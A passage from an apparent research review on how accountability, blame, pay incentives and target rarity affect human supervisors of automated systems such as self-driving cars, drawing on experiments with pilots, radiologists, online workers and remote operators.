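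The subject of the expected questions mattered, not just the expectation of being questioned. Students who expected the experimenter to ask about speed or tracking had the same reason to try harder, but they still followed the aid into its errors. Holmström and Milgrom's model of divided effort would predict this. Managers in remote assistance can easily hold assistants to account for handling time, but on this evidence, doing so would not lead assistants to catch more of the software's mistakes.

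The task made it easier for accountability to work, though, because the students always had a perfectly reliable source to check against, and checking took a second or two. A remote assistant looking at a blurred image has no such source, and a test driver has to keep checking for months rather than an hour.

### Why professional pilots did not respond

Mosier and Skitka's team ran a parallel experiment with professional pilots, who flew simulated flights where they could make both kinds of error. This time the accountability instructions had no significant effect on performance. When the researchers then compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt, those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka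 and colleagues, 1996) and *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) both reported this link for students and pilots.

The link among the pilots is only a correlation, because the experimenters randomly assigned the instructions but not how accountable the pilots felt. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check the instruments, in which case making a careless colleague feel accountable might achieve nothing. Checking everything carefully could also lead pilots to describe themselves as accountable. Self-reports from these flights may also be unreliable, because pilots who described their decisions often "remembered" cues that had never appeared. The researchers also looked for the link after their planned comparison had failed, which makes a chance finding more likely.

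The instructions may have worked on students and not on pilots for several reasons. One possible reason is that experiments with professional pilots are usually small, since pilots are hard to recruit, and a small experiment can easily fail to detect a real effect. If accountability reduced errors by half a standard deviation, which psychologists consider a medium-sized effect, an experiment with 12 pilots in each of two groups would detect it only about one time in five.

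Pilots may also have felt accountable before the experiment began. They answer to an airline and a regulator throughout their careers, and an extra conversation with a researcher adds little to that. This can't fully explain the result, because some pilots did not report feeling accountable, and the instructions could have changed that. Perhaps the instructions were too weak, since pilots know that a researcher cannot suspend their licence. Students taking part for course credit have less experience of serious scrutiny and may find the same instructions more daunting.

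The most likely explanation seems to be a small sample combined with a weak instruction, but the experiment can't separate the two. Either way, working supervisors resemble the pilots more than the students, because their employers often already record or audit their work. Telling them about one more review would probably have less effect than the student results suggest.

### Reminders of duty and warnings about errors

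Later experiments also varied the quality of the automation. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss asked 52 undergraduates to identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, as expected if they sometimes followed it, but this difference disappeared among students whom the experimenters held accountable. This fits the idea that accountable people check more when the automation is poor, but the evidence is weak because, with only about 13 students in each combination of conditions, the experiment could have missed a real difference.

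In accountability experiments, the experimenter usually stays nearby, and that person's authority might produce the effect by itself. To avoid this, Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, had 40 people play a resource-sharing game with an automated partner and no authority figure present. He told half of them that an interview would follow, and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared and in their own and their partner's scores, but did not differ significantly in their combined score, their perceived workload, or how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, which seems to describe the same experiment, reports that the accountable players shared more. Accountability changed how people treated the automation without clearly improving the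 joint result. The instructions to the second group may have exaggerated the difference, because people who are told that nobody is collecting data may not take the game seriously.

Many companies and laws state only that the final decision is the supervisor's, without specifying who will ask about it. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested this kind of statement in an experiment on choosing job applicants using an AI dashboard. One group received general information about the system, another also learned that it could make errors, and a third learned that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors led people to verify the AI's recommendations more thoroughly, but the statement about responsibility did not. Across the experiment, people who verified more also chose more suitable applicants, although this too is a correlation.

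*Check the box!* defines responsibility as the duty to complete a task and accountability as the obligation to explain and justify a decision. Participants were reminded of their responsibility but not told that they would have to explain anything, so the reminder's failure is not evidence against accountability. It does cast doubt on the common practice of relying on the words "you remain responsible at all times" in a manual to keep people vigilant. The warning about errors may have worked because it raised people's estimate of the failure rate, which is enough to justify more checking in the theoretical models.

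### When accountability improves thinking

Outside automation, psychologists have studied accountability since the early 1980s, with mixed results. Philip Tetlock found that accountable people gave less weight to the information they received first. Accountability could therefore help an assistant whose software proposes a plan before they have studied the scene. In other experiments, accountability made people more cautious or more agreeable but not more accurate.

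Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this work in 1999 and tried to explain the differences. According to Wilkins's summary, the benefits were usually largest when people learned of their accountability before making a decision and did not know the audience's views. Lerner and Tetlock also found that it helped if the audience cared about accuracy and about how people reached a decision, not only about how it turned out.

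People who don't know what their audience thinks have to anticipate objections from several sides, so they look for weaknesses in their own reasoning. If they know the audience's views, they can just say what it wants to hear. If they learn of the review only after deciding, they can no longer change the decision, so they put their effort into defending it.

A supervisor who knows their audience's views well may choose defensively, taking the action that will be easiest to justify, whether or not it is safest. Suppose that a team lead complains whenever a car blocks traffic. An assistant who expects to justify a stop to this person does not need to think hard about the scene, because waving the car on will avoid the conversation. After a widely reported crash, the same team lead may praise every stop, and the assistant can then avoid trouble by stopping the car at the slightest doubt.

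The difference between process and outcome accountability matters especially in this job because crashes are a poor measure of how carefully someone supervises. A reviewer applying outcome accountability checks whether there was a crash, while one applying process accountability checks whether the supervisor looked in the right places and responded sensibly to what they saw. Suppose again that one miss in a hundred ends in a crash, and that a careful supervisor misses five hazards a year and a careless one ten. About 95% of careful supervisors and 90% of careless ones will then finish the year without a crash. If half the staff are careful, a company that punishes only crashes will leave most careless supervisors unpunished, and about one in three of the people it does punish will be careful supervisors who were unlucky.

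Judging people by outcomes can still work well where there are plenty of outcomes to judge. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, organisers randomly assigned people to be accountable for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. Those accountable for accuracy forecast better than those accountable for reasoning, and the gap widened over time. Those accountable for reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, which helped others to improve. Forecasters can learn from a long series of scores. Crashes don't give supervisors similar feedback, but replayed cases or planted tests with known answers could. A company could then judge both a supervisor's answers and how the supervisor reached them, without waiting for an injury.

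People can also game process accountability. If reviewers check only whether an assistant opened all the camera views, the assistant can open them without looking at any. Reviewers have to understand the task well enough to tell whether a well-documented decision was also careful.

### How observers judge the person at the controls

The experiments so far have studied people who expect to be judged, but whether that expectation is a fair guide to safe conduct depends on how others judge them. Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, studied both the person acting and the person judging, using 60 engineering students in pairs. One student, the actor, played a quality inspector who had to accept or reject items based on an ambiguous rectangle on a screen. The other sat behind and watched. Each pair worked with two alert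 systems that advised the actor, one about as good as the actor at spotting defects and one much better.

According to the ResQu model, a rational actor would contribute 69% of the decision with the weaker system and 12% with the better one. The actors contributed 81% and 49%, so they relied on the better system less than they should have. Their response rates imply that with the better system they caught about 78% of defects and rejected about 17% of good items. If they had always followed its advice, they would have caught 87% of defects and rejected 13% of good items. Human judgement made the result worse here, so agreeing with a machine is not necessarily a failure of oversight.

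Actors and observers both understood that the human contributed less with the better system, but the observers saw a smaller difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, actors rated their responsibility at 4.5 with the weaker system and 2.5 with the better one, while the observers' ratings fell only from 4.2 to 3.1. When Douer and Meyer asked how much more the actor had relied on the better system, the actors' answers averaged 6.2 out of 7 and the observers' averaged 5.0. The observers gave too little weight to the machine's contribution, even though they had watched every trial.

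Actors were biased in their own favour, rating their own ability above that of the weaker system although the experimenters had made the two equal. Observers who saw the weaker system first rated it slightly above the actor. When the actor and the system both kept making mistakes, actors and observers therefore blamed different things, and a supervisor and a manager who review the same incident may do the same. In an earlier study of a factory control room, Douer and Meyer found that managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the facts justified.

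People tend to explain others' behaviour by their character and neglect their circumstances, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. Tetlock found in 1985 that accountability reduces this error. An operating company might therefore get fairer reviews by making its reviewers justify their verdicts, although none of these experiments tested this.

Being observed had no visible effect on the actors, who relied on both systems almost exactly as much as in an earlier experiment without observers. This is not a strong test, because a fellow student who can neither reward nor punish creates little accountability. But it suggests that recording supervisors will not change their behaviour unless they think someone will act on the recording.

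### Blame when the person and the machine both err

Mistakes in Douer and Meyer's experiment led to a loss of points. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) asked people to judge fatal mistakes in cars with two drivers. The primary driver drove, and the secondary driver could override the primary. Either could be a human or a machine. In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver swerved into a pedestrian. In others, the primary driver was about to hit the pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing. Participants then rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

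When only one driver made a mistake, that driver received most of the blame, with no significant difference between humans and machines. When both made a mistake, participants blamed the human more than the machine, by about 17 points in the first experiment and 13 in the second. A machine that drove toward the pedestrian received 68 points of blame if the secondary driver was also a machine but only 57 for the same action if the secondary driver was a human. Participants rated human and machine drivers as equally competent, so they did not blame the machine less because they thought it less capable.

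The regression estimates of Awad and colleagues imply that a human secondary driver in the first experiment would receive about 86 points of blame for wrongly swerving and about 75 for wrongly doing nothing. In the second experiment, the figures are 83 and 70. A pedestrian dies in every story, so people seem to blame a fatal intervention somewhat more than a fatal failure to intervene, perhaps because the machine also made a mistake in the second case. A supervisor who expects such judgements has an extra reason to leave the automation alone when unsure. However, most needless interventions only cause a delay, and the comparison provides little evidence about how people judge those.

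*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* summarises research on military drones in which people held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling a strike than for launching one, but blamed artificial agents similarly for both. One possible reason is that a pilot who launches appears to have the support of the chain of command. Supervisors may similarly appear to have the company's support when they follow the automation, and to be acting alone when they override it.

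### When agreeing with the machine is the safe choice

Medicine offers a more direct test, because a radiologist can agree or disagree with an AI that reads the same scan, and a jury may later judge the result. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people, acting as jurors, read about a radiologist who was being sued after missing an abnormality. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI had also examined the scan, what it had found, and whether the jurors knew how often it was wrong.

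In all three versions of a case given to mock jurors, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When the story mentioned no AI, 56% of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. The increase from 56% to nearly 75% is large enough to take seriously, but the drop to 50% could easily be chance, since at most about 270 people read each version.

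Some jurors also learned the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its "nothing found" results that are wrong. When both radiologist and AI had missed the bleeding, this information reduced support for the patient from a half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggested that people tend to assume AI is always right, and that once they know it isn't, they become more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it.

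These percentages can go into the formula for the intervention threshold, where the intervention is reporting an abnormality. Suppose that without AI, a miss does a radiologist nine times as much harm as a false alarm, and that the harm from a miss rises and falls with the chance of losing the lawsuit.

| What the jury learns about the AI | Jurors siding with the patient | Cost of a miss | Threshold |
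|---|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% | 9 | 10% |
| AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% | 12 | 8% |
| AI missed it too | 50% | 8 | 11% |
| AI missed it too, with its error rate | About 33% | 5 | 16% |

A radiologist who wants to avoid blame should therefore report bleeding on weaker evidence when the AI has flagged it and require stronger evidence when the AI has not. Both adjustments make the radiologist more likely to agree with the AI. They add to the adjustment that anyone would sensibly make because the AI's answer is itself evidence.

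On these numbers, the extra pull toward agreeing with the AI is modest. It changes the decision only when the radiologist's own estimate is between 8% and 11%, or between 8% and 16% if jurors will hear the error rate. The pull would be stronger if agreement also excused false alarms. Suppose a false alarm counts half as much against the radiologist when the AI recommended it and twice as much when the AI found nothing. The threshold then drops to 4% after a flag and rises to 20% without one. This assumption about false alarms is a guess, because the jurors judged only missed abnormalities.

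Telling jurors how often the AI misses abnormalities, as in the last row of the table, is fair to a radiologist who had no better information than the AI did. But it also gives the radiologist less incentive to find what the AI missed, and finding those misses is the main reason for having a second reader. The same would apply to a supervisor whose employer excused every failure that the software had not flagged.

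The AI often proposes a path for a remote assistant to approve or reject. If the car then hits something, the logs will show either that the assistant followed the software's recommendation or that they overruled it and were wrong. An assistant could prefer the first record even without trusting the software. Whether real assistants think this way is unknown, because that experiment measured how jurors judged other people's decisions, and nobody in it had to make a decision while expecting to be judged.

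Radiologists who disagree with an AI may face less blame if they examine the scan both before and after seeing its result. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up experiment in which 282 people read about a radiologist who found no bleeding although the AI had flagged the scan. In one version, the radiologist looked at the images only once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, they looked once before seeing it and again afterwards. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care in the first version, against 53% in the second. The radiologist was equally wrong in both, so participants were judging the process as well as the outcome. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that the same team had earlier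 found that agreeing with the AI also lowered perceived liability.

Looking first without the AI also lets the radiologist form an opinion before the AI's answer can influence it. A control room could copy this by asking assistants to describe the scene before showing them the proposed path. Each session would take longer, so a company that scores handling time would have to allow for that. Test drivers could not do the same because they have no time for a second look.

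### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for the failures of automated systems tends to fall on the nearest human, even when that person had little control. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in her account the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. A frequently cited example is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, after which prosecutors charged the test driver but not Uber, the company testing the car.

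Parts of this claim have good experimental support. Awad and colleagues found that people blame a machine less when a human shares the mistake. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, participants rated how responsible a driver, her partly automated car and its manufacturer were for a crash, and whether she could have taken control in time. They held the driver most responsible even though they recognised that automation had reduced her ability to avoid the crash, which is close to what Elish describes.

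The crumple zone metaphor fits less well in other respects. A crumple zone absorbs force that would otherwise reach someone else, which suggests that the human takes on the machine's share of the blame. Awad and colleagues attributed the gap between human and machine mainly to a fall in the machine's rating, and they did not show that the human's rating rose to match. The company might then escape some blame without the supervisor receiving more. When only the machine made a mistake, participants blamed it, even though a human was in the car and had been driving correctly. The gap also disappeared in a third experiment, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five.

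In the first experiment of *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants read about crashes caused by a single driver, either human or machine, and blamed machine drivers more for the same mistakes. This is consistent with Elish, because there was no supervisor to blame. But it means a general tendency to forgive machines cannot explain how people assign blame when a supervisor is present.

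*The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* provides the clearest evidence on how people blame supervisors. Its participants judged the people and organisations connected with an AI or robot that had done something wrong. They considered the supervisor more responsible, and more deserving of punishment, when the system was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. They considered everyone else less responsible and less deserving of punishment when it was supervised. Elish would expect this shift of blame toward the supervisor. But participants held all these parties responsible to a broadly similar degree, so the supervisor did not completely shield the others from blame.

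Participants in these rating experiments can give the driver and the manufacturer equally high blame scores, but prosecutors and plaintiffs have to choose whom to pursue. Even a small difference in blame could decide that choice and leave one person with nearly all the consequences.

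## Experiments on pay and the size of the stakes

Researchers can vary pay more precisely than blame. They can offer one cent or fifty cents for a correct answer, or keep total pay the same and change what people are paid for. Most such experiments recruit online workers, give them an AI adviser that is sometimes wrong, and record how often they accept its wrong advice. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance, and it is the laboratory equivalent of a supervisor failing to intervene when an automated system makes a mistake.

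### One cent or fifty

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked 114 online workers to find the way out of large mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI, set to be wrong on about a quarter of the mazes, suggested one. Everyone earned a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, in random order. With about eight mazes in each half, participants could earn $4 at the higher rate, as much as the base pay for the whole session, and 8 cents at the lower rate.

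The workers accepted fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate. Vasconcelos and colleagues report the difference only in the units of their statistical model, as 0.93 (95% interval 0.41 to 1.46). If these units are log-odds, which are usual for yes-or-no outcomes, a person who accepted 30% of wrong suggestions at 50 cents would accept about 52% at 1 cent. The analysis does not cover overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the workers also found more exits.

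Half of the workers also saw the AI's proposed route drawn on the maze. Wrong routes went through a wall, so these workers could check a suggestion by following the line instead of solving the maze. Over-reliance was 2.47 lower in this group on the same scale, more than two and a half times the effect of multiplying the bonus by fifty. In the effort formula, a company can make checking worthwhile by raising the bonus or reducing the effort, and here reducing the effort did more. However, explanations from real AI systems seldom expose their mistakes so clearly.

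The design probably made money look more effective than it would be at work. Each person experienced both rates, and 50 cents seems generous next to 1 cent, while a supervisor on a steady wage has no such contrast. Some participants also said they enjoyed the mazes, which may have made them more willing to put in extra effort.

### A bonus for accurate fact-checking

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a bonus on more realistic work. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot were factually accurate. Some did their own online research unaided. Others also saw the web searches and quotations that an AI fact-checker had collected, and a third set also saw its reasoning and verdicts. Some workers could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay by completing at least six ratings and getting at least 80% of them right. Others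 did the same tasks for the hourly pay alone. Each comparison group had about 70 workers.

The comparison covered 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was low and its verdicts were right only about 60% of the time. The bonus did not make people more accurate overall. With the bonus, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 68.9% among people working alone and fell from 73.3% to 72.4% among those who saw the searches and quotations. It also fell slightly from 69.8% among those who saw the AI's verdicts as well. These differences are all small enough to be due to chance.

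People working alone did seem to benefit on the sentences that the AI had judged wrongly, which were also harder for humans, with accuracy rising from 61.4% to 67.1%. This is weak evidence, because the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049) and was one of many comparisons.

There was no sign that the bonus reduced over-reliance on the AI. The regression results imply that workers who saw a wrong verdict from the AI judged only about 40% of these sentences correctly, whether or not they could earn a bonus. The comparison is imperfect because the assisted groups with a bonus worked a week later than those without.

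The bonus did make people slower, which suggests they were trying harder. Perhaps the extra effort achieved little because more searching does not settle every factual claim, whereas anyone who traces a maze patiently will find the exit. The instructions had also told all the workers why fact-checking matters and asked them to put quality before quantity, so those without a bonus may already have been doing nearly as well as they could.

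The payment rule may also have given workers too little reason to improve. Suppose a worker rates 14 sentences in an hour, about the average pace. Improving from 70% to 75% accuracy would raise their chance of reaching the 80% target from about 16% to about 28%, which is worth about 12% of an hour's pay. A worker who thought they couldn't reach the target had no financial reason to try.

### Paying people to think for themselves

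In the model by Holstein and colleagues described earlier, paying people only for correct answers can make copying the AI the sensible choice. The researchers tested whether a different payment rule would change this in an experiment with 180 online workers and 30 distorted photographs.

The workers had five minutes to sort as many photographs as they could into 16 categories. For each one, they saw the AI's answer and a rough indication of its confidence. They could accept the answer or solve the photograph themselves on a new screen that didn't show the AI's answer. The researchers assigned 60 people to each of three payment rules, all with a maximum payout of £1.80. The first group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. The second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 if they had solved the photograph themselves. The third earned 3 pence for a correct answer, plus 6 for solving the photograph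 themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

| What earned money | AI's answer accepted outright | Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | Accuracy | Accuracy where people outdo the AI | Photographs finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 51% | 17% | 64.3% | 49.9% | 25.4 |
| Correct answers, and solving any photograph | 13% | 45% | 63.2% | 48.2% | 26.9 |
| Correct answers, and solving when the AI was unsure | 20% | 32% | 65.3% | 57.3% | 23.6 |

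Both bonuses greatly reduced the share of the AI's answers that people accepted outright, but accuracy barely changed. One reason is that some people chose to solve a photograph and then entered the AI's answer. Often they honestly agreed with it, since people who solve more photographs will more often reach the AI's answer by themselves. But several participants wrote that they had agreed with the AI and chosen to solve only to collect the bonus.

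Holstein and colleagues report that the third rule raised accuracy, with very small p-values, but their method of weighting participants seems to overstate the certainty. The overall gain is only 0.09 standard deviations, which is normally indistinguishable from chance with 60 people in each group. The gain on photographs where people do better than the AI is larger, at about 7 percentage points or 0.25 standard deviations, but it could also be due to chance. Outright acceptance fell by more than 1.3 standard deviations under either bonus, so that effect is almost certainly real.

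The third rule also slowed people down and increased the mental effort they reported. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs finished gives about 15 correct answers per person under this rule, compared with 16 under the ordinary rule and 17 under the second. If remote assistants took this much extra care, it would take more of them to handle the same queue.

For a supervisor, the second rule resembles a credit for every intervention, needed or not, and it had the drawback that theory predicts. The third rule resembles extra pay for careful work whenever the software reports that it is unsure. This suits remote assistance, where the software requests help, better than test driving, where the most dangerous failures may occur when the software is confident but wrong. The third rule also led to some needless checking, with outright acceptance falling from 73% to 52% on photographs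 where the AI was better than people.

### When there is rarely anything to find

In the maze and fact-checking experiments, the AI was wrong between a quarter and two fifths of the time, but a supervisor of a good automated system may wait days for an error. Psychologists who study visual search have tested how such rarity affects people, often with airport security and cancer screening in mind.

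In the best-known experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools among other objects in an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Experience does not remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research that found it in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers, who notice fewer of the road hazards they meet when hazards become rare.

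As automation improves, supervisors become more likely to miss each remaining failure. If the software fails half as often but the supervisor misses twice the share of failures, just as many get past both. In Wolfe's experiment, targets became fifty times rarer and the miss rate rose only fourfold, so people missed fewer targets in total. But a company would badly overestimate how much protection its supervisors provide if it assumed they still caught 93% of failures, as they did when failures were common.

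Some of these misses are a reasonable response to rarity. Under the formula for the best criterion, a searcher should demand 99 times stronger evidence when the share of images with a target falls from 50% to 1%. If searchers in Wolfe's experiment made false alarms as often as misses when targets were common, someone with the same ability to tell targets from non-targets who cared equally about both errors would do best to miss about 53% of the rare targets. The searchers missed only 30%, so on that assumption they adjusted less than the best criterion would require. At a real airport, even this adjustment would be bad for safety, because a missed weapon is much worse than a needless bag search.

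If this explanation is right, payoffs should be able to reverse the effect. In *Homo economicus in visual search*, Navalpakkam, Koch and Perona (2009) asked people to find a familiar object in a cluttered scene, and varied both how often it appeared and what they gained or lost for finding or missing it. People detected fewer objects when these were rare, but larger rewards for finding them offset this. After accounting for people not perceiving twice the money as twice the reward, the researchers concluded that participants earned the most they could have expected to.

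Payoffs must change a lot to offset a strong effect of rarity. If targets fall from 50% to 1% of images, the penalty for a miss must rise 99-fold relative to the penalty for a false alarm to keep the best criterion the same. People may also respond to rewards less than the formula assumes. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal. But when reward and frequency favored different targets, frequency had the stronger effect.

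Payoffs can change how much evidence people demand, but people may miss some targets because they are not looking properly. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compared how often the minds of 60 members of the public wandered when 10% or 50% of images contained a target, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason for missing rare targets. A searcher whose mind has wandered is not weighing a miss against a false alarm, so a bonus would help only if it kept their attention on the task. Short experiments cannot show whether it would do that through a 12-hour shift.

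Lapses of attention probably matter more for test drivers than for remote assistants, because a driver watches for hazards that can appear and pass within seconds. An assistant looking at a stopped car can examine the scene again, unless a target for handling time discourages it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws a similar distinction between the brief signals used in older vigilance research and a radiologist's image, which stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on.

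Rare kinds of failure are also easy to overlook when other kinds are common. In *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific objects and for anything belonging to a broader category. When both kinds of target were equally common, people missed 23% of those in the broader category and 9% of the specific objects. When only one target in five was from the broader category, they missed 37.5% of those and 5% of the specific objects, so rarity seems to have widened the gap. By analogy, an assistant who spends most of the day helping cars around parked vans might be slow to recognise a flooded road, and a bonus for the total number of correct answers would give them little reason to look for one.

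*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe's team tried. Neither having people work in pairs nor forcing them to answer more slowly improved detection. The slower answers resemble those in the fact-checking experiment, in which the bonus made people slower but no more accurate overall. The only remedy that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and searchers received feedback. It also caused more false alarms, as the theory of planted tests predicts. Having two people examine the same images can also catch more targets. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known cases did not raise sensitivity above what two screeners achieved this way.

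Motives other than money also matter. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in doing the task for its own sake, reduced people's tendency to miss rare targets. A company may therefore get some vigilance without a bonus by making the work interesting or explaining why it matters. False feedback also helped, but a company that misled its supervisors about their performance could hardly expect them to trust its other safety messages.

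### Why small bonuses are a poor stand-in for a job or a life

Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed 97 papers on experiments in which online workers made decisions with an AI. Only 52 mentioned a bonus, and eight did not mention pay at all. Most gave no reason for the amounts paid. In one experiment, participants earned $1 for finishing and another $5 if their accuracy was above 65%. In another, they gained 5 cents for a correct prediction and lost 2 cents for a wrong one. In a third, the researchers told participants that at least the top half would earn a $2 bonus, then paid it to everyone.

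These differences make it hard to compare experiments. A participant who earns $5 for reaching 65% accuracy has good reason to take care near that level but almost none once safely above it, whereas one paid for each correct answer has the same reason throughout. If one team finds more over-reliance than another, its payment rule may be the cause. Only 12 of the 97 papers discussed how incentives might have affected the results. The few that deliberately varied incentives had conflicting results, and in one the amount at stake had no effect on people's trust in a model.

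Researchers often add a bonus to make an experiment resemble a decision with real stakes, but Kaur and colleagues question whether it does. One problem is that the AI is wrong so often in these experiments, which raises the expected payoff from checking. Suppose that people in the maze task miss every wrong suggestion without careful checking, and only half of the wrong ones with it. If the AI is wrong on a quarter of mazes, checking raises the chance of a correct answer by 12.5 percentage points. That is worth about 6 cents per maze with the 50-cent bonus and about an eighth of a cent with the 1-cent bonus. If the AI were wrong once in 1,000 mazes, a check would be worth only a fortieth of a cent with the 50-cent bonus, less than with the 1-cent bonus in the experiment. Researchers would have to pay $125 per correct maze to make a check worth 6 cents again.

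A real supervisor can also lose a job or licence, whereas an online worker who does badly still gets the base pay. People often feel losses more strongly than equal gains, so the threat of dismissal might have a larger effect than a bonus of the same value. It might also lead supervisors to make defensive choices or hide mistakes, which a maze experiment would not reveal.

No one can die because an online worker misidentified a photograph. The possibility of killing someone might keep a supervisor alert without any bonus, in which case extra pay would change little. It might also frighten them into freezing or stopping the car unnecessarily. Experiments with only cents at stake cannot show which of these would happen, or how often. They are better evidence about how people respond to a payment rule than about how much more vigilant a given sum would make a supervisor.

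### What to pay for

Experiments give mixed support for the idea that bigger bonuses make people more vigilant. Increasing the bonus fiftyfold reduced over-reliance in mazes, where people could always find the right answer by checking patiently. A bonus worth an hour's pay did not reduce it in fact-checking, where checking might not settle the question. If a remote assistant has a blurred image, higher pay may not help until the cameras are better.

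Changing what people were paid for had a clearer effect on behaviour, even with the same maximum payout. With an extra 3 pence for solving a photograph, outright acceptance of the AI's answers fell from about half to an eighth. But because the payment depended on choosing to solve, people could earn it by pressing a button and copying the answer. Rewarding independent checks therefore makes most sense when the company can verify them, for example by recording an assistant's description of the scene before the software shows its own.

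In the search experiments, payoffs changed how often people reported a rare target. That result also fits the prediction that supervisors would step in more readily if the company stopped penalising needless stops, though its cars would then make more of them.

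## Comparisons of remote and on-board operators

Test drivers face a much greater personal risk than participants in pay experiments, who can lose only a few cents. A test driver can die in a crash, while a remote driver who makes the same mistake would not be hurt. According to the shared-fate hypothesis, people who face no danger from an accident accept a higher risk of one.

The threshold model only partly supports the hypothesis. In the earlier example, bodily danger raised a test driver's loss for a missed intervention from 9 to 99, and their threshold for stepping in fell from 10% to 1%. But stepping in can also endanger the person on board. For example, a truck may hit the car from behind if they brake hard on a fast road. If that danger raised the loss for a needless stop from 1 to 11, the threshold would return to 10%, or 11 / (11 + 99). Shared fate should therefore make people more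 willing to intervene only when intervening is much safer for them than doing nothing.

### Drone crashes and casual voices

Researchers who study remotely piloted aircraft have discussed the hypothesis for years. In the 2021 article *Remote control*, Joslin applied it to airliners that would fly with one pilot on board and a backup pilot on the ground. If the pilot on board became incapacitated, the backup would make decisions for the passengers without sharing their fate. Joslin argues that accident reports on uncrewed aircraft show a "laissez-faire and disconnected attitude" among remote pilots that led to unnecessary high-risk manoeuvres. As evidence, he quotes transcripts from US military crashes, including one in which someone says "we're not sure what the aircraft is doing" and later adds "Yeah, we crashed."

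The casual tone is startling, but people can sound casual while trying hard. The first remark also shows that the crew lacked information, which being frightened would not have given them. Because all the transcripts come from crashes, they do not show whether remote pilots talk this way more often than on-board pilots.

DroneLife (2026), a trade publication, links the absence of shared fate to attention tunnelling, in which a pilot concentrates so hard on one thing, such as the telemetry, that they miss the aircraft drifting toward an obstacle. However, *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a chapter on the human factors of these aircraft that Hobbs wrote at NASA's Ames research centre, lists the effect of shared fate on decisions among the questions that researchers have yet to answer.

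Accident rates alone don't show how being on board affects an operator's safety decisions, because remotely piloted and crewed aircraft also differ in their equipment. Hobbs reports that in 2015 the US Air Force lost its MQ-9 drones in accidents at a rate of 4.0 per 100,000 flying hours, compared with 0.41 for its crewed aircraft. The US Army reported 49.3 accidents per 100,000 hours for remotely piloted aircraft and 4.4 for crewed ones. Hobbs attributes part of the gap to uncertified components and a lack of backup systems, and part to badly designed controls. One pilot shut down the engine while trying to lower the landing gear, because the two switches were next to each other.

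A pilot on board a failing aircraft also tries to save it because that usually saves the people inside, whereas a remote pilot may do better to crash it deliberately somewhere empty. Before flying a drone over wildfires in 2007, NASA identified more than 280 places where it could land or crash in an emergency. A remote pilot who crashes at one of these sites rather than attempt a risky approach across a town loses the aircraft but protects people on the ground, so a higher loss rate can partly reflect sensible decisions.

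### What else changes with the seat

Moving an operator out of the vehicle removes the physical danger to them, but it also changes what they can see, hear and feel. A pilot on board can smell a fire or feel the aircraft level off. One remote pilot whom Hobbs and his colleagues interviewed had a stuck throttle and didn't realise the aircraft was still climbing until it was 300 feet above the altitude he had set. Another remote pilot apparently didn't know their aircraft was upside down shortly before it crashed.

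Remote pilots also see the results of their commands late. A command takes about 100 milliseconds to reach an aircraft through a nearby ground antenna, and the camera image takes time to come back. Over a satellite link, the pilot may wait a second or more to see the result. The camera may also give only a narrow view of the surroundings, which Hobbs compares to looking through a drinking straw. However, Hobbs expects a well-designed display of nearby aircraft to give a remote pilot a better picture of the traffic than an on-board pilot gets by looking out of a window.

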